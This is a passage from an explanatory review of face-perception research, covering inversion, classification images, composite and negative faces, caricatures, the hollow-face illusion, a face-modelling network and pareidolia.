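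But the shape of a curve is weak evidence about the number of processes. With tests every 30 degrees, a smooth curve can easily look like a jump. For example, an S-shaped (logistic) curve centred on 105 degrees with a scale of 10 degrees completes 64 per cent of its change between 90 and 120. Conversely, if each viewer switches abruptly but at a different angle, the average over viewers will be smooth.

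Lewis and Glenister think the ratings from Murray and colleagues look continuous but nonlinear. They cite an earlier experiment in which Lewis tested the detection of Thatcherised faces at every 10 degrees of rotation and found a continuous, nonlinear change. Other researchers had put Thatcherised faces on a rotating card and found that the faces switched between looking normal and looking grotesque at 90 to 120 degrees. This is limited evidence of an abrupt change, because a viewer who has to choose between two words will switch somewhere even if the impression changes smoothly.

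The newest data don't settle whether the effect of turning a face is sudden or gradual. Utz and Carbon (2026), in *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion*, had 27 students judge whether faces at seven angles were grotesque. For Thatcherised faces of the students' own race, average response times stayed between 797 and 824 milliseconds up to 90 degrees, then rose to 893 at 120 degrees and 956 at 180. An S-shaped curve centred on 117 degrees accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in these seven averages, and a straight line for about 85 per cent. However, the curve has four adjustable parameters and the line has two, and a standard comparison that penalises extra parameters favoured the line. Accuracy on the same faces fell without much of a jump, from 92 per cent at 60 degrees to 83 at 90 and 76 at 120.

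Williams and colleagues tested faces rotated in 45-degree steps in their flicker task and also found an S-shaped rise in response times, centred on 90 degrees. They interpret this rise as a gradual loss of configural information. The effect of rotation seems fairly likely to be nonlinear, but nobody has shown that it involves a sudden switch.

Lewis and Glenister's own experiment is better evidence for two effects, because it compares two measures instead of relying on the shape of one. Twenty-one students learned the names of computer-generated faces. They then chose which of two images showed a named person. The images were either whole faces that differed in one feature, or eyes, noses or mouths alone. When the images were upright, the students did better with whole faces than with single features. This advantage was about as large at 90 degrees, although accuracy was lower overall, but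 it was no longer significant at 180 degrees. So the first quarter turn harmed recognition of whole faces and single features about equally, while the second harmed mainly whole faces. However, accuracy on single features already averaged only 64 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so it had less room to fall.

### Classification images

Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues (2004) posed a major challenge to the configural account in *Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing*. They wanted to measure which parts of a face people use, without deciding beforehand what counts as a feature or a configuration.

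On each trial, an observer saw one of two faces, A or B, for half a second under random visual noise, like the snow on an untuned television. The observer then chose which face it was from clear pictures of both. The noise was different every time, so it sometimes made A look more like B. Averaging the noise from many trials shows which parts of the image influenced the answers.

Let $N_{AB}$ be the average of the noise patterns on trials where A appeared and the observer answered "B", and similarly for the other three combinations. The classification image is

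$$C = (N_{AA} + N_{BA}) - (N_{BB} + N_{AB})$$

The first bracket contains the noise from trials with the answer "A", and the second contains the noise from trials with the answer "B". Suppose the noise makes one pixel on an eyebrow one unit lighter or one unit darker. The observer answers "A" on 60 per cent of trials when the pixel is lighter and on 40 per cent when it is darker, whichever face is shown. The average noise at that pixel is then +0.2 on trials with the answer "A" and −0.2 on trials with the answer "B", so $C$ is 0.8. At a pixel that the observer ignores, all four averages are close to zero, and so is $C$. In practice a single pixel has a tiny influence, so each observer did 10,000 trials in each condition.

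Seven observers had to tell apart two female faces, two male faces, or both pairs. The researchers set the contrast of the faces so that observers were right about 71 per cent of the time. Observers needed 53 per cent more contrast to reach this level with upside-down faces than with upright ones, so the inversion effect occurred even with only two faces to tell apart.

The classification images looked similar for upright and upside-down faces. About 75 per cent of the pixels with a statistically significant influence lay around the eyes and eyebrows for upright faces, and about 77 per cent for upside-down ones, although this region made up only 12.6 per cent of the image. The number of significant pixels did not differ consistently between the two orientations.

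But observers used those pixels more effectively when the faces were upright. The best possible strategy in this task is to weight each pixel by the difference between the two faces at that point. The observers' classification images correlated with this ideal pattern 1.72 times more strongly for upright faces than for upside-down ones. Sekuler and colleagues concluded that people look for information in the same places but extract it less efficiently when a face is upside down. They suggested that this may simply be because people have more practice with upright faces.

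A classification image captures only influences that add up pixel by pixel. It would miss a process that responds to an eye only in combination with a particular eyebrow, as a configural process might well do. To check for such processes, the researchers calculated how well each observer would have done if only the additive influences mattered. Observers did slightly better than this, but by a similar amount for upright and upside-down faces. The calculated efficiency accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in actual efficiency, and adding the orientation of the face did not significantly improve the prediction.

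*Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception* (Rossion, 2008) replied that finding the same useful features in both orientations does not rule out a qualitative change. This seems right for the location of the useful pixels, which is about equally likely under both accounts. The faces in each pair differed most around the eyes and eyebrows, so any sensible method would concentrate there. The check on non-additive processes is stronger evidence against a qualitative change. If upright faces engaged a special process that combines features, observers should have exceeded the additive prediction by more for upright faces than for inverted ones, but they did not.

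That check covers only one unusual task, in which people see the same two faces thousands of times through heavy noise. Sekuler and colleagues acknowledge that different non-additive processes might contribute equally whether a face is upright or upside down, and that such processes might matter more when faces are easy to see. They also leave open whether their account can explain the Thatcher illusion, but suggest that people may simply extract less emotional information from an upside-down face.

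Pachai and colleagues later investigated why people recognise upside-down faces less efficiently. They asked 32 people to identify ten faces obscured by visual noise, made up mainly of stripes in one direction. Horizontal noise interfered with identifying upright faces more than vertical noise did, which makes sense because horizontal contours, such as the eyebrows and mouth, carry the most information about identity. The direction of the noise made much less difference when the faces were upside down. People who relied more on horizontal contours were also better at identifying upright faces and were impaired more by inversion.

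This fits the idea of lost efficiency, but it also makes the dispute less clear-cut. An observer who stops favouring horizontal contours uses the image both less well and differently. Whether that counts as a quantitative or a qualitative change depends partly on how much detail one uses to describe the observer's method.

### Does inversion harm spacing more than features?

The configural account predicts more specifically that inversion should make changes in spacing hard to see but have little effect on how easily people see changes in the features themselves. Experimenters have tested this many times by changing the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth in some faces and changing or replacing the features in others.

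Studies differ widely on how much inversion impairs the perception of facial features. In 17 published studies that tested changes to both the features and the spacing between them, inversion reduced performance on spacing by an average of 26 per cent of the largest possible drop. The drop for features ranged from nothing to more than the drop for spacing. When five more studies that tested only features are included, about a third of the 22 showed the classic pattern, in which inversion has essentially no effect on features.

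Much of this variation depends on how the experimenters changed the features. In one comparison, people detected changes in spacing 78 per cent of the time in upright faces and 63 per cent of the time in upside-down ones. When the features changed in both brightness and shape, accuracy was 84 per cent in both orientations. When they changed only in shape, turning the faces upside down reduced accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, about as much as for spacing. The most natural explanation is that people can notice a lighter eye or darker lips without perceiving the face as a whole, so turning the face over makes little difference to how well they detect such changes.

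In another experiment, inversion reduced recognition of a feature by its shape from 73 to 54 per cent when the feature was part of a face, but had no harmful effect when people saw a nose by itself. This suggests that when people perceive an upright face as a whole, they take in the exact shapes of its features as well as their spacing. However, Lewis and Glenister found that people recognised isolated features better upright, perhaps because the pictures in their study were more detailed than those in earlier experiments.

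These results count against a simple division between features and spacing, but they don't show that people process upright and upside-down faces in the same way. In *Distinguishing the cause and consequence of face inversion*, Rossion (2009) accepts a version of this point and argues that inversion disrupts holistic processing, the perception of a face as a whole. On this account, the perception of spacing tends to suffer more because a distance always involves at least two features, while a viewer can inspect a single feature alone. Rossion concludes that trouble with spacing does not show that distances are especially important for recognising people.

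Rossion also blames methodological problems for findings that inversion impaired the perception of features as much as spacing. This explanation fits some of the studies. One, for example, replaced the eyes and eyebrows together, which also changed the distance between them. But other experimenters replaced one feature at a time in the same position and still found large effects. The differences also can't be due only to some changes being easier to see, because in the comparison above all three kinds of change were about equally easy to see in upright faces.

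Goffaux and Rossion (2007), in *Face Inversion Disproportionately Impairs the Perception of Vertical but not Horizontal Relations*, found that inversion greatly harmed the perception of vertical distances, such as how high the eyes are, but had only a moderate effect on the perception of horizontal distances and features. Vertical distances also suffered most when faces were turned by 90 degrees, so the difference seems to follow the axes of the face rather than those of the screen. This is awkward for any account based on spacing in general. The argument that every distance involves two features doesn't by itself predict the difference, but Rossion's account can accommodate it if judging the height of the eyes requires using more of the face than judging the gap between them.

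### Do individual differences separate the two kinds of processing?

If people use different processes for upright and upside-down faces, someone who is good at one might be no better than average at the other. Yin found that volunteers who did better with upside-down faces even did slightly worse with upright ones, although with the other materials, people who did well in one orientation tended to do well in the other.

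Later studies have mostly found the reverse. In *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025) examined data from 133 people who matched unfamiliar faces by identity or by emotion. In every task, scores for upright faces correlated highly with scores for upside-down ones. They also describe earlier experiments by Megreya and Burton, in which such correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. By contrast, performance with upright familiar faces had little or no relation to performance with upright unfamiliar ones.

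Megreya and Burton propose that people match unfamiliar faces largely by comparing images, whichever way up the faces are, and use a different process for faces they know. A high correlation can also come from attention or effort, so it doesn't prove that the processes are the same. But if they are right, the inversion effect for strangers' faces, which Yin and many later researchers used in their experiments, may be weak evidence of how people recognise their friends.

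### Is the upright advantage learned?

Most people see far more upright faces than upside-down ones, so their advantage in recognising upright faces could come entirely from experience. It could also come partly from an evolved mechanism, since newborns look more at upright faces. The two explanations are hard to separate because nearly everyone's experience favours upright faces, as evolution would.

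Duchaine and colleagues studied a rare exception, 42-year-old Claudio, who was born with a joint condition that left his head rotated back almost 180 degrees. He therefore usually sees other people's faces the opposite way up from his own. Experience alone would make him better with upright faces, as other people are. An evolved mechanism alone would instead make him better with upside-down faces, which match the orientation of his own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Claudio and for 22 people of similar age.

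| Task | Others, upright | Others, upside down | Claudio, upright | Claudio, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a face | 89.5 | 57.6 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Matching identity | 82.5 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| Finding a Thatcherised face | 95.8 | 51.0 | 91.5 | 75.0 |

Claudio showed no clear advantage for upright or upside-down faces when detecting faces or matching identity, and Duchaine and colleagues concluded that experience and evolution both contribute to these abilities. He did better with upright faces in the Thatcher task, which suggests that noticing flipped eyes and mouths depends more on experience.

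The conclusion depends on Claudio having seen many more upright faces than upside-down ones, but no record of this exists. The researchers rely on what he and his mother told them, their own observations, and his upright advantage in the Thatcher task. They also acknowledge that his unusual experience might have caused an evolved face system to deteriorate, so that he did the tasks in some other way. His identity results fit this possibility quite well, since he scored about as well in both orientations as other people do with upside-down faces, but he was far better than they were at detecting upside-down faces, which fits it less well.

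Other evidence also suggests that experience matters. Sixteen hours of training with upside-down faces reduced the inversion effect in one study, although three studies with less training found little or no benefit. In Utz and Carbon's study, Caucasian students who had had very little contact with Black people detected 98 per cent of upright Thatcherised Caucasian faces but only 75 per cent of Black ones. Part of that gap may be because the students were less willing to answer "grotesque" for Black faces, since they were also right more often about unaltered Black faces than about unaltered Caucasian ones.

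### What inversion can establish by itself

The inversion effect shows that people's face recognition is tuned to the upright orientation. In memory tasks like Yin's, this tuning matters more for faces than for several other familiar objects. We can't tell from the effect what information the tuned process extracts, because turning a face over disturbs many things at once, including the direction of its shading, its overall layout, the shapes of its features and the distances between them. We would expect a large drop in accuracy from either a loss of holistic processing or a general loss of efficiency.

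Evidence from brain damage provides some independent support for separate processes. *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks* (2019) notes that some patients who have trouble recognising objects can handle upright faces well but not upside-down ones. Some people with prosopagnosia lack the usual advantage for upright faces. These cases suggest that upside-down faces depend more on the system that recognises objects, though inferring normal function from damage is uncertain.

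Researchers have not settled whether the change is gradual or sudden, how far it applies to familiar faces, or how much of it is learned. They can train networks on faces to test what experience alone produces. Another proposal is that the effect comes from the way the visual cortex maps the image. To test whether people combine the parts of an upright face, an experimenter needs to keep one part the same and change another. In the composite effect, for example, changing the bottom half of a face alters how the unchanged top half looks.

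## What do mixed, negative and hollow faces reveal?

### Composite faces

A composite face joins the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, made composites from photographs of familiar people and asked volunteers to name one half. When the halves lined up, they seemed to fuse into a stranger's face, and people named either half more slowly than when the halves were shifted apart sideways. Alignment made little difference when the composites were upside down.

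Researchers usually infer that people perceive an upright face holistically. Doing so is a sensible heuristic because, outside a laboratory, the two halves of a face always belong to the same person, so the mouth is good evidence about whose eyes are above it. In a composite, the halves come from different people, so the same evidence is misleading.

Murphy, Gray and Cook (2017) explain in *The composite face illusion* that the control conditions rule out some simpler explanations. The ignored half is still close by when the halves are misaligned, so its presence alone can't explain the effect. An upside-down composite has the same unbroken outline as an upright one, so the outline can't explain it either. The ignored half also affects judgements of expression, sex, age and attractiveness.

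Some of the best evidence comes from people who don't make the error. Murphy and colleagues describe a study of twelve people whose cataracts had deprived them of visual experience for their first three to six months. Years later they showed little or no composite effect, and they were better than other people at matching halves of aligned composites. A general weakness in face perception would have made them worse at this task.

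The composite face effect also occurs with left and right halves. Quinn, Burton and Andrews (2025), in *A composite face effect for vertically divided faces*, joined half of a celebrity's face to half of a similar-looking stranger's and asked 64 students whether a particular half was familiar. With left and right halves, the students were right 93.5 per cent of the time when the halves were aligned and 95.5 per cent when they were misaligned. With top and bottom halves, the figures were 90.8 and 94.3 per cent. The two effects did not differ significantly on a measure that combined speed and accuracy.

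These results also suggest that the brain combines the left and right halves of a face after the earliest stages of vision, because the halves go first to opposite sides of the brain when someone looks at the middle of the face. The word "fuse" overstates the effect, though. Alignment made recognition harder, but people still got more than nine in ten right.

James Tanaka and Martha Farah reported the related part-whole effect in 1993. People who had studied a set of faces were better at picking out a person's nose when they saw it within the whole face than when they saw it alone. The two whole faces they chose between differed only in the nose, so the rest of the face gave no clue to the right answer. The advantage disappears for upside-down faces. This counts against the explanation that memory generally works better when a test resembles what people studied, because that should help with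 upside-down faces too.

Some psychologists concluded that people store a face as a whole without separate parts. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) object that people in Tanaka and Farah's study got 65 per cent of the isolated parts right, where guessing would give 50 per cent, so they must have had some access to the parts.

### What produces the composite effect?

Several mechanisms could make one half of a face affect the other. One proposal is that an upright, intact face triggers processing that the brain reserves for faces. The Gabor jet model offers a possible explanation without face-specific processing. It uses a set of filters at each landmark, such as the pupil, to measure light and dark stripes of different widths and directions. Five widths and eight directions give 40 numbers per landmark. The largest filters centred on an eye extend well down the face, so a different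 mouth changes the numbers that describe the eye.

A third possibility is that people have learned which features go together. Researchers have modelled this with principal component analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which a set of faces varies. If angry eyes always came with angry mouths in that set, no dimension will correspond to angry eyes above a happy mouth. The model then has to represent such a composite as a blend of whole expressions, which gets both halves wrong.

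All three accounts predict the basic effect, so telling them apart requires more unusual pictures. The effect is about as strong in photographic negatives as in ordinary photographs, and it also appears with simple cartoon faces. Murphy and colleagues suggest that this favours a top-down account, in which knowledge of faces shapes what people see. But negatives are weak evidence against the filter account, because swapping light and dark reverses the sign of a filter's response without changing how much of the face the filter covers. The mouth would therefore still affect filter responses at the eye.

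A better argument for the top-down account is that the ignored half seems to have no effect when experimenters keep it out of awareness by flashing patterns to the other eye. But the brain may process a suppressed image too weakly for any mechanism to use it.

The effect might also come from the way vision groups parts of any object. *Breakdown of holistic face processing with vertical displacement* (Curby, 2026) tested this by moving the halves apart vertically. An earlier study had found that a gap of half the face's width disrupted the effect, and its explanation was that such a long face is biologically implausible. Curby found that even a gap of a quarter of the width weakened the ignored half's influence. The same happened with abstract patterns whose lines continued from one half to the other. A line pattern can't be biologically implausible, so Curby attributes the change to a loss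 of grouping.

This is convincing evidence against the implausibility explanation. It is weaker evidence that faces and line patterns share a mechanism, since a gap could disrupt two separate ones. Kurbel, Meinhardt-Injac and colleagues (2021), in *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit*, also found that the composite effect was equally strong whether the halves matched well or clearly didn't belong together. If the effect depends on grouping, one might expect badly matched halves to interfere less, although they still touched and lined up.

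### Do the measures of holistic processing agree?

In most composite experiments, people now see two composites and say whether the top halves are the same, instead of naming anyone. In the original version of this matching task, the bottom halves always differ, and holistic perception leads people to answer "different" when the top halves are identical. But some people are inclined to answer "different" anyway, which can distort the measured effect.

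A newer version, called the complete design, adds trials with identical bottom halves. It measures how much better people do when both halves lead to the same answer than when they lead to opposite answers. Critics object that this difference also includes ordinary conflict between responses, which is unrelated to how a face looks. People's scores on the two versions do not correlate, according to Murphy and colleagues.

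There is little doubt that the composite effect exists. A meta-analysis of 48 studies by Richler and colleagues found a large effect and no sign of publication bias, the tendency for journals to leave out negative results. Researchers disagree about what the effect measures. Some studies have found that people with a large composite effect also have a large part-whole effect, while others have found no relation. In *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences*, Leong (2026) still describes measures of holistic processing as lacking a clear construct.

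Low correlations can also come from noisy measurement. The highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If these were 0.3 and 0.5, two measures of the same ability would correlate at only about 0.39. Both effects are differences between conditions, which are often unreliable, so a correlation near zero in a small study is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

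Other findings also give reason to doubt that the composite effect captures what makes people good at recognising faces. Murphy, Gray and Cook (2020), in *Inverted faces benefit from whole-face processing*, list several studies that found no link between the effect and face recognition ability, and others in which people with lifelong face blindness showed a normal effect.

In their own, more direct experiments, people judged the sex of a face that they saw either whole for about half a second or through a narrow window that moved across it for seven seconds. The window prevents people from taking in distant features together, so if only upright faces benefit from holistic processing, it should impair judgements of upright faces much more than of upside-down ones. It did in the first two experiments, but upside-down faces were also harder to judge when seen whole, which left less room for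 performance to drop. Once the researchers made whole faces equally hard to judge in both orientations, the window impaired performance by a similar amount in each.

Response times can test the strongest version of the holistic account, in which the brain pools information from both halves before deciding. Cheng and Little (2025), in *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, had people sort simple drawn faces by a rule that required both the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. Each of these could be hard (H) or easy (E) to judge. The researchers then calculated

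$$\text{MIC} = (T_{HH} - T_{HE}) - (T_{EH} - T_{EE})$$

where $T_{HE}$, for example, is the average response time when the eyes are hard and the lips are easy. Suppose a hard judgement takes 600 milliseconds and an easy one takes 300. The table shows the times that three simple mechanisms would produce.

| Mechanism | Both hard | One hard | Both easy | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half after the other | 1,200 | 900 | 600 | 0 |
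| Both at once, separately | 600 | 600 | 300 | −300 |
| Both pooled into one decision | 300 | 200 | 150 | +50 |

The data best fitted a mixture of the first two mechanisms. People seemed to process the halves one after the other on some trials and both at once on others, and misaligning the halves made one-after-the-other processing more common. There was no strong evidence of pooling, even though similar drawings produced a composite effect in a separate experiment. So a composite effect doesn't by itself show that people pool the halves into one object. However, Fifić and Townsend found some evidence of pooling in an earlier experiment with drawn faces. Learning to sort drawings by rule also may not involve the same processes as recognising a friend.

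### The Clinton and Gore picture

In 1996 the vision scientists Pawan Sinha and Tomaso Poggio published a picture of Bill Clinton with a second man standing behind him who has Clinton's eyes, nose and mouth. According to Scientific American, only the hair belongs to Al Gore, Clinton's vice-president, yet viewers at first see Gore. This suggests that hair and head shape can override the inner features of a face.

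The strongest rival explanation is that viewers guessed who the man was from context, without looking closely at his face, because a man in a suit standing behind Clinton in the 1990s was often Gore. The picture combines Gore's hair with his usual place, so it can't show which matters more. Presenting the altered face by itself would separate the two.

Other research gives some reason to think context matters. Murphy and colleagues note that people tend to match unfamiliar faces by hair and face shape, but are better at using the inner features of faces they know. Most viewers knew both of these men's faces well, so the inner features should have helped them. Viewers may still have relied on hair and face shape. Or the hair may have changed how the inner features looked, as one half of a composite face changes how the other half looks, so that viewers used the inner features and were still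 wrong. The picture doesn't show which happened.

### Photographic negatives

A photographic negative swaps light and dark but leaves every edge and distance unchanged. No information is lost, since swapping them again restores the original. Yet people find even famous faces hard to recognise in negative. This suggests that they rely on which parts of a face are lighter or darker, as well as on edges and distances.

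Line drawings provide some independent support. *Face Recognition by Humans* (Sinha, Balas and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which people recognised 90 per cent of a set of photographs but just 47 per cent of drawings that showed only their contours. A good portrait artist's drawing is much easier to recognise, probably because its lines also convey light and dark areas. Consistent with this, such drawings are harder to recognise in negative.

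There are two long-standing explanations for why faces are hard to recognise in photographic negatives. One is that a negative reverses shading, the way brightness varies with the slope of a surface, so the viewer may misjudge the face's shape. The other involves pigmentation, the way skin, lips and hair reflect light. In a negative, dark eyebrows on lighter skin become pale eyebrows on darker skin, which matches poorly with how people remember the face.

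Researchers can separate these explanations by using computer models of faces that are the same colour all over, which have shading but no differences in pigmentation. If reversed shading causes the difficulty, people should find these faces much harder to recognise in negative. In two studies, people were not significantly worse at recognising them in negative. Another study found that negatives did disrupt the use of shading, but only for faces lit from above. Sinha and colleagues conclude that both pigmentation and shading matter. Pigmentation has somewhat better support, though the non-significant results don't rule out a small effect of shading.

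Gilad, Meng and Sinha proposed a third explanation in 2009. Under most lighting, the eyes are darker than the forehead and cheeks, and people may rely on a few such relations instead of on exact brightness. The researchers made negatives in which only the region around the eyes had its normal contrast, and people recognised these much better than full negatives. The other two explanations don't easily account for this result, since most of the face still had reversed shading and the wrong pigmentation.

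Another explanation is that the eye region is very informative by itself. People can name many celebrities from the eyes or eyebrows alone, so restoring that region might help even if the rest of the face contributed nothing. The experiment supports the contrast explanation only to the extent that people do better with the restored face than with the eye region by itself.

Negatives of faces still produce a normal composite effect, so the difficulty in recognising them probably doesn't come from trouble combining the parts of a face. Turning a face upside down weakens both recognition and the composite effect, so inversion and negation seem to disrupt different things.

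### Erased eyebrows and squashed faces

Removing a feature is a simple way to test whether people use it. In an experiment that Sinha and colleagues review, Sadr and colleagues digitally erased either the eyebrows or the eyes from photographs of 50 celebrities. People recognised fewer faces without eyebrows than faces without eyes or unaltered faces.

As a cue, eyebrows have the advantage of being large and dark enough to see from a distance, and they sit on a ridge where shadows affect them less than they affect the eyes. The result also fits the classification images of Sekuler and colleagues, in which most of the influential pixels lay around the eyes and eyebrows.

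But erasing a feature can mislead people as well as deprive them of information. Viewers can disregard missing eyes because the face has obviously been edited, but they may take missing eyebrows as evidence that this is somebody else, since a person could really look like that. Covering the eyebrows with a grey patch would hide them without suggesting that the person has none.

A change that doesn't impair recognition can be just as informative as one that does, provided that some serious account predicted it would. Celebrities' faces remain as easy to recognise when the picture is squashed to a quarter of its width. Suppose a face in the original picture has eyes 60 millimetres apart, a mouth 50 millimetres wide and a nose 50 millimetres long. Squashing leaves the eyes 15 millimetres apart and the mouth 12.5 millimetres wide, but the nose is still 50 millimetres long. The ratio of the distance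 between the eyes to the length of the nose falls from 1.2 to 0.3, while its ratio to the width of the mouth stays at 1.2.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that people recognise faces by ratios within one dimension, such as one width to another, which don't change when a face is squashed. If people compared absolute distances with memory, or widths with heights, they should have been bad at recognising squashed faces. Using ratios within one dimension would also help with real faces, since turning the head narrows its image somewhat as squashing does.

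Alternatively, people may notice that the whole picture is squashed and correct for it before they compare any distances. The experiment rules out only a direct comparison of the distances in the picture with those in memory. The experiments with upside-down faces found that people can notice small changes in spacing when they compare two pictures, but this doesn't show that they need those distances to recognise someone.

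Blurring similarly tests whether recognition depends on fine detail. People recognised more than half of a set of familiar faces at a resolution of only 7 by 10 pixels, and their accuracy reached its maximum at 19 by 27. Much of the information people need to recognise a familiar face must therefore survive at these low resolutions.

### Caricatures and aftereffects

A caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes a face from the average. If $x$ is a list of measurements of a face and $m$ is the same list for the average face, then

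$$x_k = m + k(x - m)$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the original face, and $k = 1.5$ gives a caricature that exaggerates every difference from the average by half. A negative $k$ gives an "anti-face", which differs from the average in the opposite direction, so a person with a long nose has an anti-face with a short one.

People recognise caricatures at least as well as accurate pictures, and sometimes better. If they recognised faces by finding the closest match to an accurate memory, they should do better with accurate pictures. Sinha and colleagues report the common interpretation that the brain encodes how each face differs from an average, perhaps exaggerating the differences.

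But a system that stores no average could also recognise caricatures better than accurate pictures. Suppose a viewer knows two people, one with a nose 52 millimetres long and one with a nose of 54, and the average is 50. If the measurements are noisy, the viewer can sensibly decide between them by comparing squared distances. For an accurate picture of the second person, the squared distance is $2^2 = 4$ from the first person and 0 from the second, a difference of 4. For a caricature with a 56-millimetre nose, it is $4^2 = 16$ from the first and $2^2 = 4$ from the second, a difference of 12. The caricature matches the second person less closely, but it is better evidence that the picture shows the second person rather than the first. The average matters here only because most faces are near it, so exaggerating a face away from the average usually moves it away from other people's faces.

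This rival explanation also fits the finding that caricatures help most when pictures are poor, such as line drawings or very brief displays, because people are then most likely to confuse one face with another.

Aftereffects are a second line of evidence. After looking at an angry face for about 30 seconds, people see a half-angry, half-scared blend as scared, and after a scared face they see it as angry. Similarly, after looking at someone's anti-face for long enough, people see the average face as that person.

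Tired cells in the retina can't fully explain these errors, because the expression aftereffect occurs even when people look at the first face with one eye and the blend with the other. Face aftereffects also persist when the picture's size or rotation changes. Sinha and colleagues consider these aftereffects strong evidence that people encode faces relative to an average.

An average nose looks long after people look at short ones, but this does not seem to establish that the brain measures faces against an average. The brain could instead have many groups of cells, each responding most to a different nose length. Looking at short noses would weaken the response of the groups tuned to them, and the remaining activity would make an average nose look long. No group would need to represent the average as a reference point. Showing people the average face itself could help distinguish the two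 accounts. If the brain measures faces against an average, this should change little. If it uses many groups of cells, slightly long noses should then look longer and slightly short ones shorter.

### The hollow-face illusion

The inside of a mask usually looks like a normal face that bulges towards the viewer. Scientific American describes a hollow mask of Albert Einstein that seems to turn and follow people as they walk past. A hollow mask rotating on a turntable appears to turn the wrong way.

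People make this error even though their two eyes receive information about the mask's true depth. In *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012) asked people to look at the tip of the nose on virtual masks and measured how their eyes turned inwards or outwards. The eyes moved towards where the nose appeared to be, not where it was. The error therefore affects eye movements as well as what people report. However, the movements were about half as large as for normal masks, so the information about true depth still had some influence.

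Gregory attributed the hollow-face illusion to people's lifelong experience of faces, which makes a hollow face a very unlikely interpretation. Hill and Bruce proposed instead that people assume objects in general are convex. *The turn of the dice* reviews evidence for both. People are more likely to see a hollow face as convex when it is upright than when it is upside down, which suggests that knowledge of faces contributes. But they also see most hollow moulds of other objects, including unfamiliar ones, as convex. People probably have a general preference for convexity that is stronger for faces.

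Many explanations add an assumption that light comes from above. Its role is easy to get wrong. For a matt surface, the brightness at each point is

$$I = \rho\,(n_x l_x + n_y l_y + n_z l_z)$$

Here $\rho$ is how much light the surface reflects, $n$ is the direction the surface faces, and $l$ is the direction of the light, with $z$ pointing towards the viewer. Hollowing out a face reverses $n_x$ and $n_y$ at every point, and moving the light to the opposite side reverses $l_x$ and $l_y$, so the two changes cancel. A hollow face lit from above therefore has the same shading as a normal face lit from below, apart from cast shadows.

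The assumptions that faces are convex and that light comes from above agree only when a hollow mask is lit from below. When the mask is lit from above, assuming overhead light would lead people to see it correctly. They see a normal face lit from below instead, so the assumption of convexity must be stronger. This makes sense if the visual system is making a best estimate, as in the motion illusions of Weiss and colleagues. If normal faces are 10,000 times as common as hollow ones, and light from above is 20 times as common as light from below, the odds still favour a normal face by 500 to 1.

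Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, built a working model of this kind of explanation. They used a graphics program, based on laser scans of 200 heads, that draws a face from its three-dimensional shape, its surface colouring, the direction of the light and the pose of the head. They then trained a convolutional network to recover those causes from the picture. In the training pictures, light came from above and below equally often, so the network could not have learned to expect it from above.

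The researchers tested people and the network on a version of the illusion in which the face changed in steps from normal through flat to fully hollow, while the light always came from above. People rated how high the light was or how deep the face was. Other people did the same for normal faces with the light at nine different heights.

People and the network both judged the height of the light fairly accurately with normal faces. As the face became hollow, both placed the light lower, and most of this change came near the point where the depth reversed. Both also judged hollow faces to be flatter than normal faces that appeared to be lit the same way, and by a similar amount.

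The verbal explanation, that people assume faces are convex, predicts which way they will misjudge the light on a hollow mask. The model also predicts how their judgements will change at each step towards that mask, and how much flatter the face will look. The network calculates its answer in a single pass, without anything like a deliberate comparison of hypotheses, so what looks like reasoning about shape and light can come from a learned response to the image. Its training had no bias towards overhead light, so the illusion doesn't require one.

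Some of this success was almost guaranteed. The network describes every face as a variation on an average, normally shaped head, so it cannot ordinarily describe a hollow one. Light from below is then the natural way to explain the shading. The gradual pattern and the amount of flattening are better evidence because neither follows as directly from this restriction.

Yildirim and colleagues compared their network with one that others had trained to tell people apart. Estimates of light and depth from that network fitted people's judgements significantly worse, and for depth they were barely better than chance. The researchers take this as evidence that human face perception recovers the causes of an image and isn't just tuned to identity. But they acknowledge that an ordinary network trained to estimate light or depth directly might also reproduce the illusion. The comparison is therefore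 stronger evidence against identity training than for their own design.

The model explains normal performance as well as errors. People judged whether two pictures showed the same stranger, and the model's measure of similarity correlated with their answers at 0.71 for ordinary pictures, 0.62 when the second picture was a grey sculpture, and 0.55 when it was a distorted face with little information about shape. The identity network did about as well on the ordinary pictures but significantly worse on the other two kinds.

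The network doesn't settle the dispute between Gregory's explanation and Hill and Bruce's. It was trained only on convex faces, so it could not learn whether convexity is special to faces or common to most objects. It also receives one picture at a time, so it can't explain why people override the information from their two eyes. A network trained on pairs of views of many objects, some of them hollow, would test both explanations better.

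## Why do people and networks see faces in objects?

Face pareidolia is seeing a face in an object that has none, such as an electrical socket, a pepper or a cloud. A hollow mask has the features of a real face, whereas a socket only has holes in roughly the right places. People who see a face in a socket still know it is a socket, so the error is in how they detect faces, not in what they believe about the object.

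### What false alarms reveal

A false alarm is an answer of "face" when no face is there, and a miss is a failure to report a face that is there. Suppose a detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and answers "face" when the total exceeds a threshold $c$:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n > c$$

The weights are the detector's template. If the images contain only random noise, the detector will sometimes answer "face" because the noise happens to be light and dark in the right places. When the noise is Gaussian and independent at each pixel, with an average of zero, the average of all the false alarms is proportional to the template:

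$$\text{average of } x_i \text{ over false alarms} = k\,w_i$$

Here $k$ is the same positive number for every pixel, so we can infer the template from the content of the false alarms and the strictness of the threshold from their frequency.

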